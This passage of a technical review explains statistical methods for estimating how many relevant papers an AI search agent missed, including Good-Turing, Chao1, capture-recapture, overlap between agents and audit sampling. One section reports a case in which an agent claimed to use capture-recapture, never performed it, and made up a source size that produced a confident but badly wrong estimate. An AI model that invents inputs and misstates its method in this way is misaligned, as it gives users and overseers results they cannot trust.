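They generally prefer a method in which a model predicts a lower and an upper limit, and calibration then moves both limits outwards or inwards by the same amount. The same correction would work on a range that the agent states itself. If the agent says "40% to 80%" and the true ratio is 90%, the score for that case is +10 points. If the true ratio is 60%, the score is −20 points, because the range could have been 20 points narrower on each side and still contained the true ratio. The tester ranks these scores as before.

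Calibrating each subject area separately would guarantee 90% coverage within each area. SeekerGym's 15 Wikipedia groups have about 40 subsets each, so using half of the subsets for calibration would provide about 20 cases per group, enough to compute a 90% interval but too few to make it stable. These 20 cases also come from at most eight articles. A topic outside these groups would have no interval.

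These changes don't address the difference between random subsets and real searches. To do that, the agent has to search topics with known totals and estimate how complete its results are when a user would ask. Kim and colleagues wanted to compare models on identical material, but someone calibrating a single agent needs errors from the kind of searches that agent performs. SeekerGym's runs would be a good place to start. Each model searched all 120 Wikipedia articles, so asking it for an estimate at the end of one search per article would give 120 separate cases.

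The intervals would still refer to the share of one article's passages. To get an interval for the share of all the papers on a topic, someone would have to compile reasonably complete lists of papers for dozens of topics similar to the user's.

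## Estimating what is unseen from the search record

An agent's search record, the log of everything its queries returned, contains evidence of how complete the search was, even without a list of known papers to check against. The search nearly missed any item that it returned only once, so if there are many such items, it probably missed others. Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate how many species live in an area from the animals they have caught, and statisticians have used it to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew from the words he wrote.

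### Will the next result be new?

*Missing mass* is the probability that the next draw from a source shows an item not seen before. In a search, each result counts as one draw. If *n* draws include *f*₁ items that appeared exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is

missing mass ≈ *f*₁/*n*.

The formula goes back to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) restate it, along with several successors, in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*. McCabe and Huang (2026) note in *SENECA* that one can view it as a leave-one-out method, which shows why it works. The method removes one result from the record and looks for the same item among the rest. If the item isn't there, that result would have been new had it come last. Repeating this for all *n* results gives *f*₁ that would have been new, or a share of *f*₁/*n*.

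If item *i* has probability *pᵢ* of appearing in any one draw, the expected number of items seen exactly once in *n* draws is Σ *npᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by *n* gives the estimate's expected value, Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. This is also the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 draws, because each item contributes its probability if all *n* − 1 draws missed it. The estimate is therefore right on average for a sample one draw smaller, and McCabe and Huang give its bias for the full sample as at most 1/*n*.

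Suppose an agent's queries return 100 relevant results covering 60 distinct papers. Of these papers, 40 appear once, 10 appear twice, and the other 10 account for the remaining 40 results. The estimated missing mass is the number of papers that appear once divided by the number of results, or 40/100, so the next relevant result has about a 40% chance of being a new paper. The bias of this estimate is at most one percentage point, but random error matters more. By the error bound that McCabe and Huang cite, a typical error with 100 results can be about 8 percentage points in unfavourable cases.

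### From a probability to a number of papers

A user usually wants to know how many papers are missing. The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower bound on that number using the items seen once and the items seen twice. Let *f*₀ be the number of items never seen and *f*₂ the number seen twice. Their expected values are

- *f*₀: Σ (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ
- *f*₁: Σ *npᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹
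- *f*₂: Σ ½*n*(*n* − 1)*pᵢ*²(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻².

Apart from the constants, each term in the middle sum is the square root of the product of the matching terms in the other two. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, (Σ*ab*)² ≤ Σ*a*² × Σ*b*², then limits how small *f*₀ can be. For large *n*, it gives *f*₀ ≥ *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), so if the search has found *S* distinct items,

total ≥ *S* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂).

In the example, this is 60 + 40²/20 = 140 papers, so the search is at most 60/140, or 43%, complete. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that corrects for bias in small samples, *S* + *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/(2(*f*₂ + 1)). This version gives 131 papers and 46%, and it still works when no item has appeared exactly twice.

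The bound is exact when every paper is equally easy to find. If some papers are much harder to find than others, the true total can be far higher than the bound. The inequality relates expected values, so "at least 140" isn't guaranteed for any single search. If 7 papers had happened to be seen twice instead of 10, with 40 still seen once, the first formula would give 174, and with 13 it would give 122.

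### Low missing mass, many missing papers

In the same example, the missing mass is 40%, and the completeness ratio is 43% or less by the Chao1 estimate. The ratio is not simply 100% minus the missing mass, because it counts every paper equally, while the missing mass describes the next draw, in which papers that are easy to find count for more.

An example from Vipulanandan and colleagues shows how much the total probability of unseen answers can differ from their share of all possible answers. Someone asked a language model 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The model gave six different answers, three of them once and two of them twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the total probability of unseen answers is 3/15, or 0.20, very close to the true value of 0.21 assumed in the example. But that 0.21 is spread over 21 unseen answers, each with a probability of 1%.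 Chao1 estimates that there are at least 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25 unseen answers. This bound is correct but nearly useless, since it is consistent with the model having given 73% of its possible answers when the true figure is 22%.

A search can have almost no missing mass and still be very incomplete. If 1,000 unseen relevant papers each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the next result, their combined missing mass is only 1%. An agent that has found 40 other relevant papers would then see almost only repeats while missing 96% of the relevant set.

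### Predicting what more searching would find

The record can also predict how many new items would turn up if the search continued. For another *tn* draws, the Good-Toulmin estimate is

new items ≈ *tf*₁ − *t*²*f*₂ + *t*³*f*₃ − *t*⁴*f*₄ + …,

where *f*ₖ is the number of items seen *k* times. Vipulanandan and colleagues say that it performs well up to *t* = 1, which doubles the sample, but can become unstable beyond that. Suppose the 10 most frequent papers in the example each appeared four times. For 25 more results, the formula predicts about 9 new papers. For 200 more, it predicts −120, because the powers of *t* have grown so large that they overwhelm the counts.

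*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) uses a smoothed version that multiplies the *k*th term by a probability that shrinks as *k* increases. With counts up to *f*₆, it gives an estimate of about 31 new papers in the same 200 extra results. That is at least possible, though the estimate depends on where the counts are cut off.

New items also become harder to find as a search goes on. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) shows that when the probabilities of items fall off as a power law with exponent α above 1, finding *D* distinct items takes a number of draws proportional to *D*^α. With α = 2, finding twice as many papers would take about four times as many results.

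### How many theorems does a model know?

These estimates assume that the draws are independent and come from the same source. Sampling from a language model can come close to this, because a tester can send the same prompt many times without showing the model its earlier answers. Li and colleagues used this approach to estimate how many mathematical theorems nine models have learned. They considered the models' own estimates of this number unreliable, because such answers are often inconsistent or exaggerated.

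They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems. They discarded any name they couldn't confirm on Wikipedia or in two mathematical databases, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem appeared. The smoothed formula then predicted how many more theorems would appear in 100 times as many answers. Five of the models show how much the share of theorems already seen can vary:

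| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

ChatGPT-3.5-turbo named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but its estimated total was lower. To check the method, Li and colleagues hid part of the answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close when the hidden part was one, two or three times as large as the visible part. Li and colleagues did not check the 100-fold extrapolation in the table this way.

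Some of their own results suggest that extrapolating that far is unreliable. They estimated Mistral-7B's knowledge at 1,723 diseases of specific body parts but only 1,276 diseases of any kind, although the second group includes the first. Their estimates for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini-1.5-flash have the same problem, with higher totals for theorems than for a broader category that includes them. The totals also changed with the prompt and the amount of randomness in the model's answers. They estimate what a model would output when prompted in one way, which may differ from its full knowledge.

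In a second experiment, models wrote database queries to find medical papers for 340 research questions. Li and colleagues counted the subject keywords attached to the correct papers. ChatGPT-3.5-turbo's queries reached 2,190 keywords, which Li and colleagues estimated to be 21% of the total. The other 79% are keywords that the model would reach if it received more questions of the same kind, so the estimate doesn't show how many papers the model missed on any of the 340 questions.

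### Small records

An agent may have only a few dozen relevant results, and with so few, changing one or two counts can shift an estimate a lot. To address this fragility, Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that pulls the estimated missing mass towards 0.5, more strongly when items seen once dominate the sample. In their example with 15 answers, it moves the estimate from 0.20 to 0.2037. With the settings they used throughout, an estimate of 0.40 could rise only to about 0.4025, which would make no difference to a user. In their simulations, the corrected estimate performed about as well as plain Good-Turing. On real text they predicted only 3% to 10% beyond the sample, which is much easier than estimating a total.

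McCabe and Huang use a different method for samples of around 10. They start with a guess for the missing mass, reduce the observed items' shares to make room for it, and spread it over an estimated number of unseen items. They then calculate the expected missing mass under that distribution, and repeat until the guess and the result agree. The method needs an estimate of how many items are unseen, so it can't supply that number.

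Reliably estimating a total of *N* items requires at least roughly *N*/log *N* draws. Ten draws are therefore too few for a total above about 35, and 100 are too few for a total above about 650. An agent with 100 relevant results on a topic that might have thousands of relevant papers should report no more than a lower bound on the total.

### Queries are not random draws

A larger sample would not solve the main difficulty for search agents, which is that they choose their queries. A search engine generally returns the same results to the same query, and an agent picks its next query after reading what it has found. Small changes in how the agent searches can produce very different estimates from the same 60 papers. The last column of this table uses the corrected Chao1 formula:

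| What happened | Results | Distinct | Seen once | Seen twice | Missing mass | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 0.40 | 131 |
| Agent repeats every query | 200 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Agent excludes known papers | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 1.00 | 1,830 |

When the agent repeats every query, each paper that had appeared once appears twice. The search then looks 100% complete, although the agent has found nothing new. Queries similar to earlier ones have the same effect, but weaker.

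When the agent excludes papers it already has, every result is new, so the search looks 3% complete. It would look that way even if only 60 relevant papers existed. Excluding known papers is a sensible way to search, so a good agent's search record may lead to a large overestimate of what is missing.

If a search engine never ranks a paper high enough for the agent to see it, the paper has zero probability of being found and adds nothing to *f*₁ or *f*₂. Suppose 200 relevant papers exist but the agent's queries can reach only 70. After finding 60, the agent may correctly estimate that it has 86% of what those queries can find, although its true completeness ratio is 30%. Spangher and colleagues state that their own estimates cover only what the same sampling process has yet to draw. The STAIRS evaluators would not have found documents that mention only the "Roman circle method", however many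 queries they ran about "trap correction". Finding such documents requires a different kind of query or a random sample of what the search left out.

Mistakes in matching papers also change the estimate. Suppose that 5 of the 40 papers seen once are preprints, and their published versions are among the other 35. Merging each preprint with its published version leaves 55 papers, 30 seen once and 15 seen twice, and lowers the estimated total from 131 to 82. Li and colleagues had to merge names such as "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem" for this reason.

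Mistakes about relevance can have a similar effect, especially late in a search, when new relevant papers are rare. Avestimehr and colleagues analyse a system that generates candidates, checks them and keeps those that pass, and their formula can be applied to a search. If 2% of results are new relevant papers and the agent accepts 90% of those, it gains 1.8 relevant papers per 100 results. If half the results are irrelevant and it wrongly accepts 5% of those, it also gains 2.5 irrelevant papers, so more than half of its apparent discoveries are mistakes. Many of these mistakes would appear only once in the search record, which would make it look as if many relevant papers are still missing.

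### When the agent runs out of ideas

SeekerGym shows that a search can level off long before it has found everything. Agents that reread their full history soon began repeating their queries, and their progress slowed early. Kim and colleagues found that agents with deduplicated notes varied their queries more and kept finding passages in the same articles.

The articles were identical, so the early plateau came from the agents' queries. With its full history, Qwen3-235B missed about 33 of a typical article's 46 passages. Kim and colleagues did not calculate missing mass, but a Good-Turing estimate would probably have made these searches look much more complete than they were, because repetitive queries mostly return repeated passages. Even with deduplicated notes, later rounds increasingly returned passages the agents had already seen, although they had not found most of the article.

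Checking that an agent's queries are varied would not be enough to rule this out. Agents that could see the article's outline wrote queries about as varied as those of agents with deduplicated notes, but they found more, probably because their queries were better aimed at the gaps.

Good-Turing and Chao1 also require counts of how often each passage appeared, which deduplicated notes discard. Giving the agent the full history preserves the counts but makes its searches worse. Software could resolve this conflict by keeping a complete log for the estimate and showing the agent only the deduplicated notes.

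Avestimehr and colleagues reach a related conclusion from a theoretical model in which the items a system accepts change what it generates next. Good-Turing can measure how repetitive one batch is, but it does not estimate how much valid material the system has yet to discover, because an item missing from the batch may have appeared in an earlier one or may be invalid. They also prove that if accepted items keep gaining an advantage over an undiscovered one, the relative chance of generating the undiscovered item falls exponentially, and the system may never find it. Keeping a fixed source of variety in the process prevents this decline, but it does not help the system find items outside that source's range.

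Their model describes retraining, so it applies to a search agent only by analogy. An agent that borrows vocabulary from the papers it has found may similarly drift away from papers that use other terms. It could write some queries before reading any results and save them for later. If those queries also stop finding new papers, that would be somewhat better evidence that little remains to be found.

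Known cases could also help correct these estimates. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues do this for a language model that is asked the same question repeatedly. They use Good-Turing to estimate the chance that the correct answer has yet to appear, then calibrate on questions with known answers. When that chance is too high, their method adds an "everything else" option to the list of possible answers. The calibration preserves the guarantee even if the model's answers do not follow the true probabilities. A tester could calibrate *f*₁/*n* in a similar way by comparing it with true completeness across an agent's past searches. The full-history runs in SeekerGym would contain the necessary counts, but the correction would hold only for an agent that keeps searching in the same way.

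### An agent that named the method and did not use it

An agent may also fail to carry out the calculation. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to estimate how many unique, high-value documents a group of sources contains. The agent has a limited budget and can draw only small samples. The instructions warn that sources may hold copies of the same documents, and direct the agent to use capture-recapture, a family of methods that estimate a total from repeated sightings. One version estimates the total from the overlap between two searches.

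The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5, drew about 30 documents from each source and had a language model rate them. In one source, 9 of the 30 were high-value. To scale up these shares, the agent assumed that each source held about 100 documents, but the three it could sample held 451, 463 and 1,498. It estimated a total of 108 high-value documents, with a range of 75 to 145, when the true number was 1,505.

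The agent named capture-recapture but never performed it, although it had already downloaded the digital fingerprints needed to recognise repeated documents. A separate reviewing system, which did not know the true total, spotted this from the record of the agent's steps. The agent did draw and rate the samples, and its arithmetic was correct, but it made up one number, which caused the error. A user who saw only the final estimate and its fairly narrow range would have had no reason to suspect the error.

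Wang and colleagues then reran the task with a note telling the agent to use the fingerprints. In one source, the agent made 450 draws and found 391 distinct documents, 336 of them once and 51 twice. Chao1 gives 391 + 336²/(2 × 51), or about 1,498, which matches the size of the largest source. The task appears to have met the formula's assumptions almost perfectly, because 450 random draws from 1,498 equally likely documents would produce about 389 distinct documents, with 333 seen once and 50 seen twice. An ordinary search is unlikely to give such an accurate estimate.

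Even so, the agent's final answer of 2,471 documents was 64% too high, and its range of 2,129 to 2,813 again missed the true number. It reduced its total by only 3% to allow for copies held by more than one source, which may have been too little. It may also have overestimated the share of high-value documents. Wang and colleagues do not separate the effects of these two possible errors.

The second attempt raised the agent's score for the estimate from 0.05 to 0.30, where 1 is the best score. Wang and colleagues reran 51 weak attempts at this kind of task with such notes. Overall scores rose by an average of 0.082, but while 27 attempts improved, 21 got worse. They did not rerun the same attempts without notes, so some of the average gain may be due to chance.

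## Comparing separate searches

An agent cannot learn from its own search record about papers that its queries never reached. A second search, run without knowledge of the first, may find some of them, and the overlap between the two lists gives an estimate of how many papers both searches missed. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace this method to studies of animals. Petersen used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish migrated into the Limfjord in Denmark, and Lincoln developed it independently in 1930 when counting waterfowl.

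### From overlap to a total

Suppose one agent finds 60 relevant papers, another finds 50, and 30 papers are on both lists. The second agent found 30 of the first agent's 60 papers, or half. If it is equally good at finding the papers that the first agent missed, its 50 papers are half of all the relevant papers, so the total is 100. Together the agents found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different papers, so they missed 20.

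If the searches find *N*ᴀ and *N*ʙ items, of which *N*ᴀʙ are on both lists, the *Lincoln-Petersen estimate* is

total ≈ *N*ᴀ*N*ʙ / *N*ᴀʙ

missed ≈ (*N*ᴀ − *N*ᴀʙ)(*N*ʙ − *N*ᴀʙ) / *N*ᴀʙ.

Comparing two agents' searches to estimate how many papers both missed assumes that one agent finding a paper doesn't change the other's chance of finding it, and that all papers are equally easy to find.

Webster and Kemp also calculate how much the estimate can vary by chance. For two searchers who each look for everything, their formula for the expected number of missed items is (*N*ᴀ − *N*ᴀʙ + 1)(*N*ʙ − *N*ᴀʙ + 1)/*N*ᴀʙ. In the example this is about 22 papers, with a standard deviation of 9, so the agents' combined completeness is roughly 72% to 86% within one standard deviation. If the agents had found a tenth as many papers (6 and 5, with 3 shared), the formulas would give 4 missed papers with a standard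 deviation of 5. Schwartz and colleagues also caution that the method may be too crude when few relevant documents exist.

Webster and Kemp give the real example of a medical review in which two people went through just over 8,000 papers. One picked out 177 and the other 265, with 171 in common, which implies that they both missed about 4 relevant papers. That estimate doesn't include relevant papers outside the set they searched.

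### Hidden papers and shared habits

Suppose the estimate of 100 is correct for the papers these two agents could have found, but there are another 100 that neither could have found, perhaps because they are in a language that neither agent searched. The counts are still 60, 50 and 30, so the estimate is still 100. But the true total is 200, so the agents have found 40% of the papers instead of 80%. More hidden papers would make the error larger. Webster and Kemp warn that the method fails most dramatically in this situation.

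The overlap between two searches can be misleading even when no paper is completely hidden. Suppose a topic has 100 prominent papers and 100 obscure ones, and each of two agents finds 80% of the prominent papers and 10% of the obscure ones. Each agent finds 90 papers, or 45% of the total. But 80 of the first agent's 90 papers are prominent, so the second agent finds about 72% of that list. Using the overlap to estimate the second agent's coverage would therefore give 72% instead of 45%. This is an effect of *positive dependence*, in which an item found by one searcher is more likely to be found by another.

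Specialists can cause the opposite error. Suppose instead that 100 papers are about adults and 100 about children. One agent finds 80% of the papers on adults and 10% of those on children, and the other agent does the reverse. Each again finds 90 papers, but now the lists barely overlap:

| | Similar agents | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on both lists | 65 | 16 |
| Different papers found | 115 | 164 |
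| Estimated total (true total 200) | 125 | 506 |
| Estimated completeness | 92% | 32% |
| True completeness | 58% | 82% |

Both kinds of error can occur in the same data. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* compares a list of disease notifications with a list of laboratory records. Severe cases may be more likely to appear on both lists, which would make the lists look too complete. But the researchers could not get one hospital's laboratory data for the first three and a half months, so cases notified from there were less likely to appear on both, which would have the opposite effect.

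One remedy is to make a separate estimate for each group. Among the papers on adults, the specialists found 80 and 10, with 8 in common, which gives the correct total of 100. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* uses separate estimates when its two sources differ in features such as age or region. An agent could similarly divide papers by subtopic, year or language. This works only if the agent knows which divisions matter, and it doesn't account for papers that neither search could reach.

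### Overlap as an upper limit

Chang and Zhang show that overlap can still provide a reliable limit if positive dependence is the only departure from independence. In the first example, 30 papers are on both lists, 30 are on the first list only, 20 are on the second only, and an unknown number *m* are on neither. The first agent found 30 of the second agent's 50 papers, and 30 of the 30 + *m* papers that the second agent missed. Under positive dependence, the first share is at least as large as the second:

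30/50 ≥ 30/(30 + *m*), so *m* ≥ 20.

The estimate of 20 missed papers becomes a minimum, and 80% becomes the maximum completeness. Hidden papers don't contradict this result, because they only add to *m*. For the same reason, overlap can't raise the lower end of the range.

According to Chang and Zhang, their condition holds, for example, when some papers are easier to find than others, every agent is more likely to find the easier ones, and the agents are otherwise independent. Specialists can violate the condition because a paper that is easy for one to find may be hard for another. The bound should then be applied within a specialism where the condition holds. If the bound exceeds the number of items left unjudged, the data contradict the assumption that the condition holds.

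Their worked example is a hypothetical conference with 1,000 submissions. Three AI reviewers nominate 200, and human experts accept 120 of those. The acceptances alone put the reviewers' completeness ratio between 13% and 100%. The conference also knows who nominated each of the 120:

| Nominated by | Accepted submissions |
|---|---|
| One reviewer only | 30 for each reviewer, 90 in total |
| Exactly two reviewers | 6 for each pair, 18 in total |
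| All three reviewers | 12 |

Of the submissions that reviewer 3 did not nominate, reviewer 1 alone nominated 30, reviewer 2 alone nominated 30, and both nominated 6. If their nominations are positively dependent, all three reviewers missed at least 30 × 30/6 = 150 acceptable submissions. The 120 they found are then at most 120/270, or 44%, of the total, which narrows the range for completeness to 13–44%.

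Other comparisons give weaker limits. Treating reviewers 1 and 2 as a single searcher and comparing them with reviewer 3 gives a minimum of 66 × 30/24, or about 83 missed submissions. Chang and Zhang take the largest minimum from the comparisons for which they assume positive dependence. They leave out sampling error, which would matter because the key comparison has only 6 shared submissions. Even if the reviewers were independent, Webster and Kemp's formulas would give about 160 missed submissions with a standard deviation of 85.

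A third reviewer's nominations can be used to test whether the first two reviewers' nominations are independent. Reviewer 3 nominated 54 of the accepted submissions. Reviewers 1 and 2 each nominated 18 of those 54, with 12 in common, so the Lincoln-Petersen estimate for this group is 18 × 18/12 = 27. The estimate is only half the known total because reviewers 1 and 2 tended to nominate the same submissions (positive dependence). *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources for this reason. The test can't detect dependence among submissions that all three reviewers missed.

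### What one more agent can add

Chang and Zhang prove that a fourth reviewer for the conference would add at most 30 acceptable submissions on average if all four reviewers are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping their labels changes none of the probabilities.

Any submission the fourth reviewer adds is one that reviewers 1, 2 and 3 did not nominate, so it is also one that reviewers 1 and 2 missed. Because the reviewers are exchangeable, the fourth is no more likely to find something those two missed than the third was. The three reviewers averaged 90/3 = 30 sole finds each, so the fourth should add at most about 30 submissions on average. In general, if *k* agents have run and *f*₁ relevant items are on exactly one agent's list, the next agent should add at most about *f*₁/*k* on average. The reasoning resembles Good-Turing, with whole agents in place of single results.

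A user can judge from this limit how much another run of the same kind could add. At the conference, it would find at most 30 of the 150 or more missing submissions. The limit does not apply to a different kind of reviewer, which could find more.

### Agreement does not show that agents are right

Chang and Zhang prove that if several agents share a representation, the fact that they agree on which papers to return can't by itself establish that they have found the right ones. None of the agents can distinguish between papers that have the same representation.

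Suppose 1,000 papers fall into two such groups. The 600 papers in one group look irrelevant, but 20% are relevant. The 400 in the other look relevant, and 70% are. The best policy is to reject the first group and pass the second, which misjudges 120 papers in each group, or 24% of all the papers. Adding agents with the same representation cannot reduce that error. If instead 80% of the first group and 30% of the second were relevant, the agents would return the same papers and agree just as often, but they would misjudge 76% of the 1,000 papers.

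*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

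Later studies express this as a number of independent votes. If *k* models have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on how one sentence relates to another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

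The evidence is mixed on whether using a model from another company helps. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses models to check product labels, the correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. But when leading models chose the better of two responses, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found correlations of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different providers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56. Leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with small open-weight models, so a weaker model might be a more independent second searcher than another leading one. Hossain and colleagues did not test this on searches.

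Shared errors do less harm when a user keeps everything any agent finds than when the agents vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A search can benefit from such differences between agents by combining their lists and checking each paper. Estimating how much the combined list lacks is harder, because the estimate depends on how likely the agents are to miss the same papers.

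### A test on known papers

The closest evidence on omissions comes from screening, in which someone reads titles and abstracts to decide which papers to keep. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, compared people and models on 1,131 records for a review about the meaning of gaze. They confirmed from the full texts that 316 were eligible. They did not calculate Lincoln-Petersen estimates, but their counts make it possible to compare the estimated number of papers that each pair missed with the known number:

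| Pair of screeners | Both kept | Only first kept | Only second kept | Estimated missed | Known missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 247 | 14 | 15 | 1 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 | 210 | 34 | 51 | 8 | 21 |
| Four assistants and GPT-5.4 | 225 | 35 | 36 | 6 | 20 |
| Lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 | 216 | 46 | 45 | 10 | 9 |
| Lead reviewer and four assistants | 212 | 50 | 48 | 11 | 6 |

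Two runs of GPT-5.4 together kept at most 87% of the eligible papers, but comparing their lists gave an estimate of more than 99% (276 of 277). Using Gemini 3 for one of the runs reduced the error but did not remove it. Pairing a model with people did not guarantee independence either, since the estimate was good with the lead reviewer but poor with the assistants.

The known numbers of missed papers are minimums, because Figalová and colleagues checked eligibility only for records that at least one of four screeners had kept: the lead reviewer, the assistants, Gemini 3 and the first GPT-5.4 run. Any eligible paper that all four rejected is missing from the table. Since the true numbers could only be higher, this strengthens the finding about running GPT-5.4 twice but weakens the evidence that the last two pairs succeeded. The lead reviewer also made the final decisions on eligibility, and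 may have favoured papers they had kept earlier.

Everyone in this test read the same records. Two search agents also choose their own queries, so the records they miss could overlap less, or overlap more if both rely on the same familiar terms.

### Making the second search different

Different models that use the same search engine still share its index and ranking, so neither can find papers outside that index. *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure* gives a small example of what other databases can add. Its search of Web of Science found 25 of 30 papers that the review team already knew to be important, and three of the five it missed were not in that database. Adding Scopus and Google Scholar raised the total to 29.

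Searching in another language can help for a similar reason. *Are greenhouse gas fluxes lower from ley or perennial fallow* reports that a known thesis did not appear in the first 300 results of English searches on Google Scholar, although a search for its title found it. The researchers thought searching in German might bring it up. This single case doesn't show how much a second language usually adds.

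A citation trail follows the references in papers already found, so it can reach papers that use different vocabulary. *Modular literature review* ran 29 extra searches to test its coverage and found eight suitable records missing from its collection. Four of those were in the reference lists of papers it had already collected. This shows that following citations can find papers that keyword searches miss, but not that the two methods miss papers independently. A trail that starts from the first agent's papers may lead mostly to well-known work and never reach a group of researchers those papers don't cite.

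Changing the model, search engine, language and method together would plausibly make two searches more independent than changing only one of them. None of these studies measured this for search agents. A tester could do so by running pairs of agents on topics where the total number of relevant items is known, then comparing the estimated number of missed items with the actual number, as in the screening table.

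The agents must also work separately. If the second agent sees the first agent's list and looks only for new papers, the overlap is zero and the formula gives an infinite total. If it borrows search terms from that list, the overlap will be too large. Each agent should keep its own complete list. Mistakes in matching papers between the two lists also distort the estimate. In the first example, failing to recognise 5 of the 30 shared papers would raise the estimated total from 100 to 120.

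Two agents that share a model and a search engine may be better treated as one source. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* similarly merges two closely related official sources of death records before comparing them with church records.

### Checking against someone else's list

A list that someone else compiled can replace the second search. Suppose an agent has found 60 relevant papers, including 30 of the 50 relevant papers cited in a published survey, or 60%. If it has also found 60% of all relevant papers, the total is 60/0.6 = 100, which is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate again. Because surveys favour prominent papers, 60% is probably too high for all relevant papers. Even if the 50 papers were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 46% to 74%.

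Lin and colleagues checked their literature search against the reference lists of the two most closely related surveys. They describe the result as relative to those lists, not as an estimate of how much of the whole literature they found. They also ran four searches of another archive, a check they describe as small and biased towards what a search engine tends to return.

The list has to be independent of the search. The marine researchers compiled their own list of 30 papers and revised their search terms until the search retrieved as many of those papers as was practical. They found 29, which they report as 96.7% "comprehensiveness", but this mainly measures how well they fitted the search to the list. A fairer test would keep the list from the searcher until the search is finished. The tester would also have to rule out the searcher copying from the survey itself, which was possible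 in some TaxoBench runs.

Another option is to ask experts what is missing. *Modular literature review* consulted an international panel, and every study the panel suggested was already in the review. This is only mildly reassuring, because experts probably favour well-known papers too.

The papers that the agent missed from an outside list can be more useful than the percentage. If most of the 20 missing papers are old or use a different name for the topic, the agent can search for more like them. After that, the list is no longer an independent check, so measuring completeness again would require a new list.

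## Sampling what the agent left out

The most direct way to estimate what an agent missed is to check a random sample of the documents it left out. In this *audit*, which lawyers call an elusion test, someone judges whether each sampled document is relevant, and the share that is relevant gives an estimate for all the excluded documents. Unlike estimates from search records and overlapping lists, an audit doesn't depend on assumptions about how the agent searched. But it requires a complete list of the excluded documents and often many judgments.

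### Three hundred documents, none relevant

Suppose an agent searches a collection of 10,000 documents and selects 200, of which 150 are relevant. An auditor draws 300 of the other 9,800 at random and finds none relevant.

The best single guess is that the agent missed nothing, but the sample may have missed relevant documents by chance. If a share *q* of the excluded pool is relevant, the chance that none of the 300 sampled documents is relevant is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% at *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. The 95% upper bound on missed documents is therefore about 1% of 9,800, or 98, so the lower bound on the completeness ratio is only 150/(150 + 98), or about 60%.

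That formula is for draws in which the same document can be picked twice. The exact calculation for draws without repeats uses the hypergeometric distribution and gives 95 missed documents, or 61% completeness. If one of the 300 documents had been relevant, the best estimate would be 33 missed documents and 82% completeness, but the certified completeness would fall to about 50%.

The bound of 98 is less than 1% of the collection, but it is large compared with the 150 relevant documents found. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly warn that if 1% of a collection is relevant, a search may have missed half of the relevant documents even when an audit shows that those it missed make up at most 0.5% of the collection.

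Certifying a higher figure takes many more judgments, even if the auditor never finds a relevant document:

| Completeness to certify | Most misses allowed | Excluded documents to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | about 290 |
| 75% | 50 | about 560 |
| 80% | 37 | about 740 |
| 90% | 16 | about 1,580 |
| 95% | 7 | about 3,060 |

The number of judgments needed also grows with the size of the pool. If an agent has found 40 relevant papers in an index of a million, certifying 80% completeness means ruling out 11 or more misses, which takes about 238,000 judgments. The STAIRS evaluators had this problem when their random sample contained no missed documents.

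### Can a cleverer audit avoid the cost?

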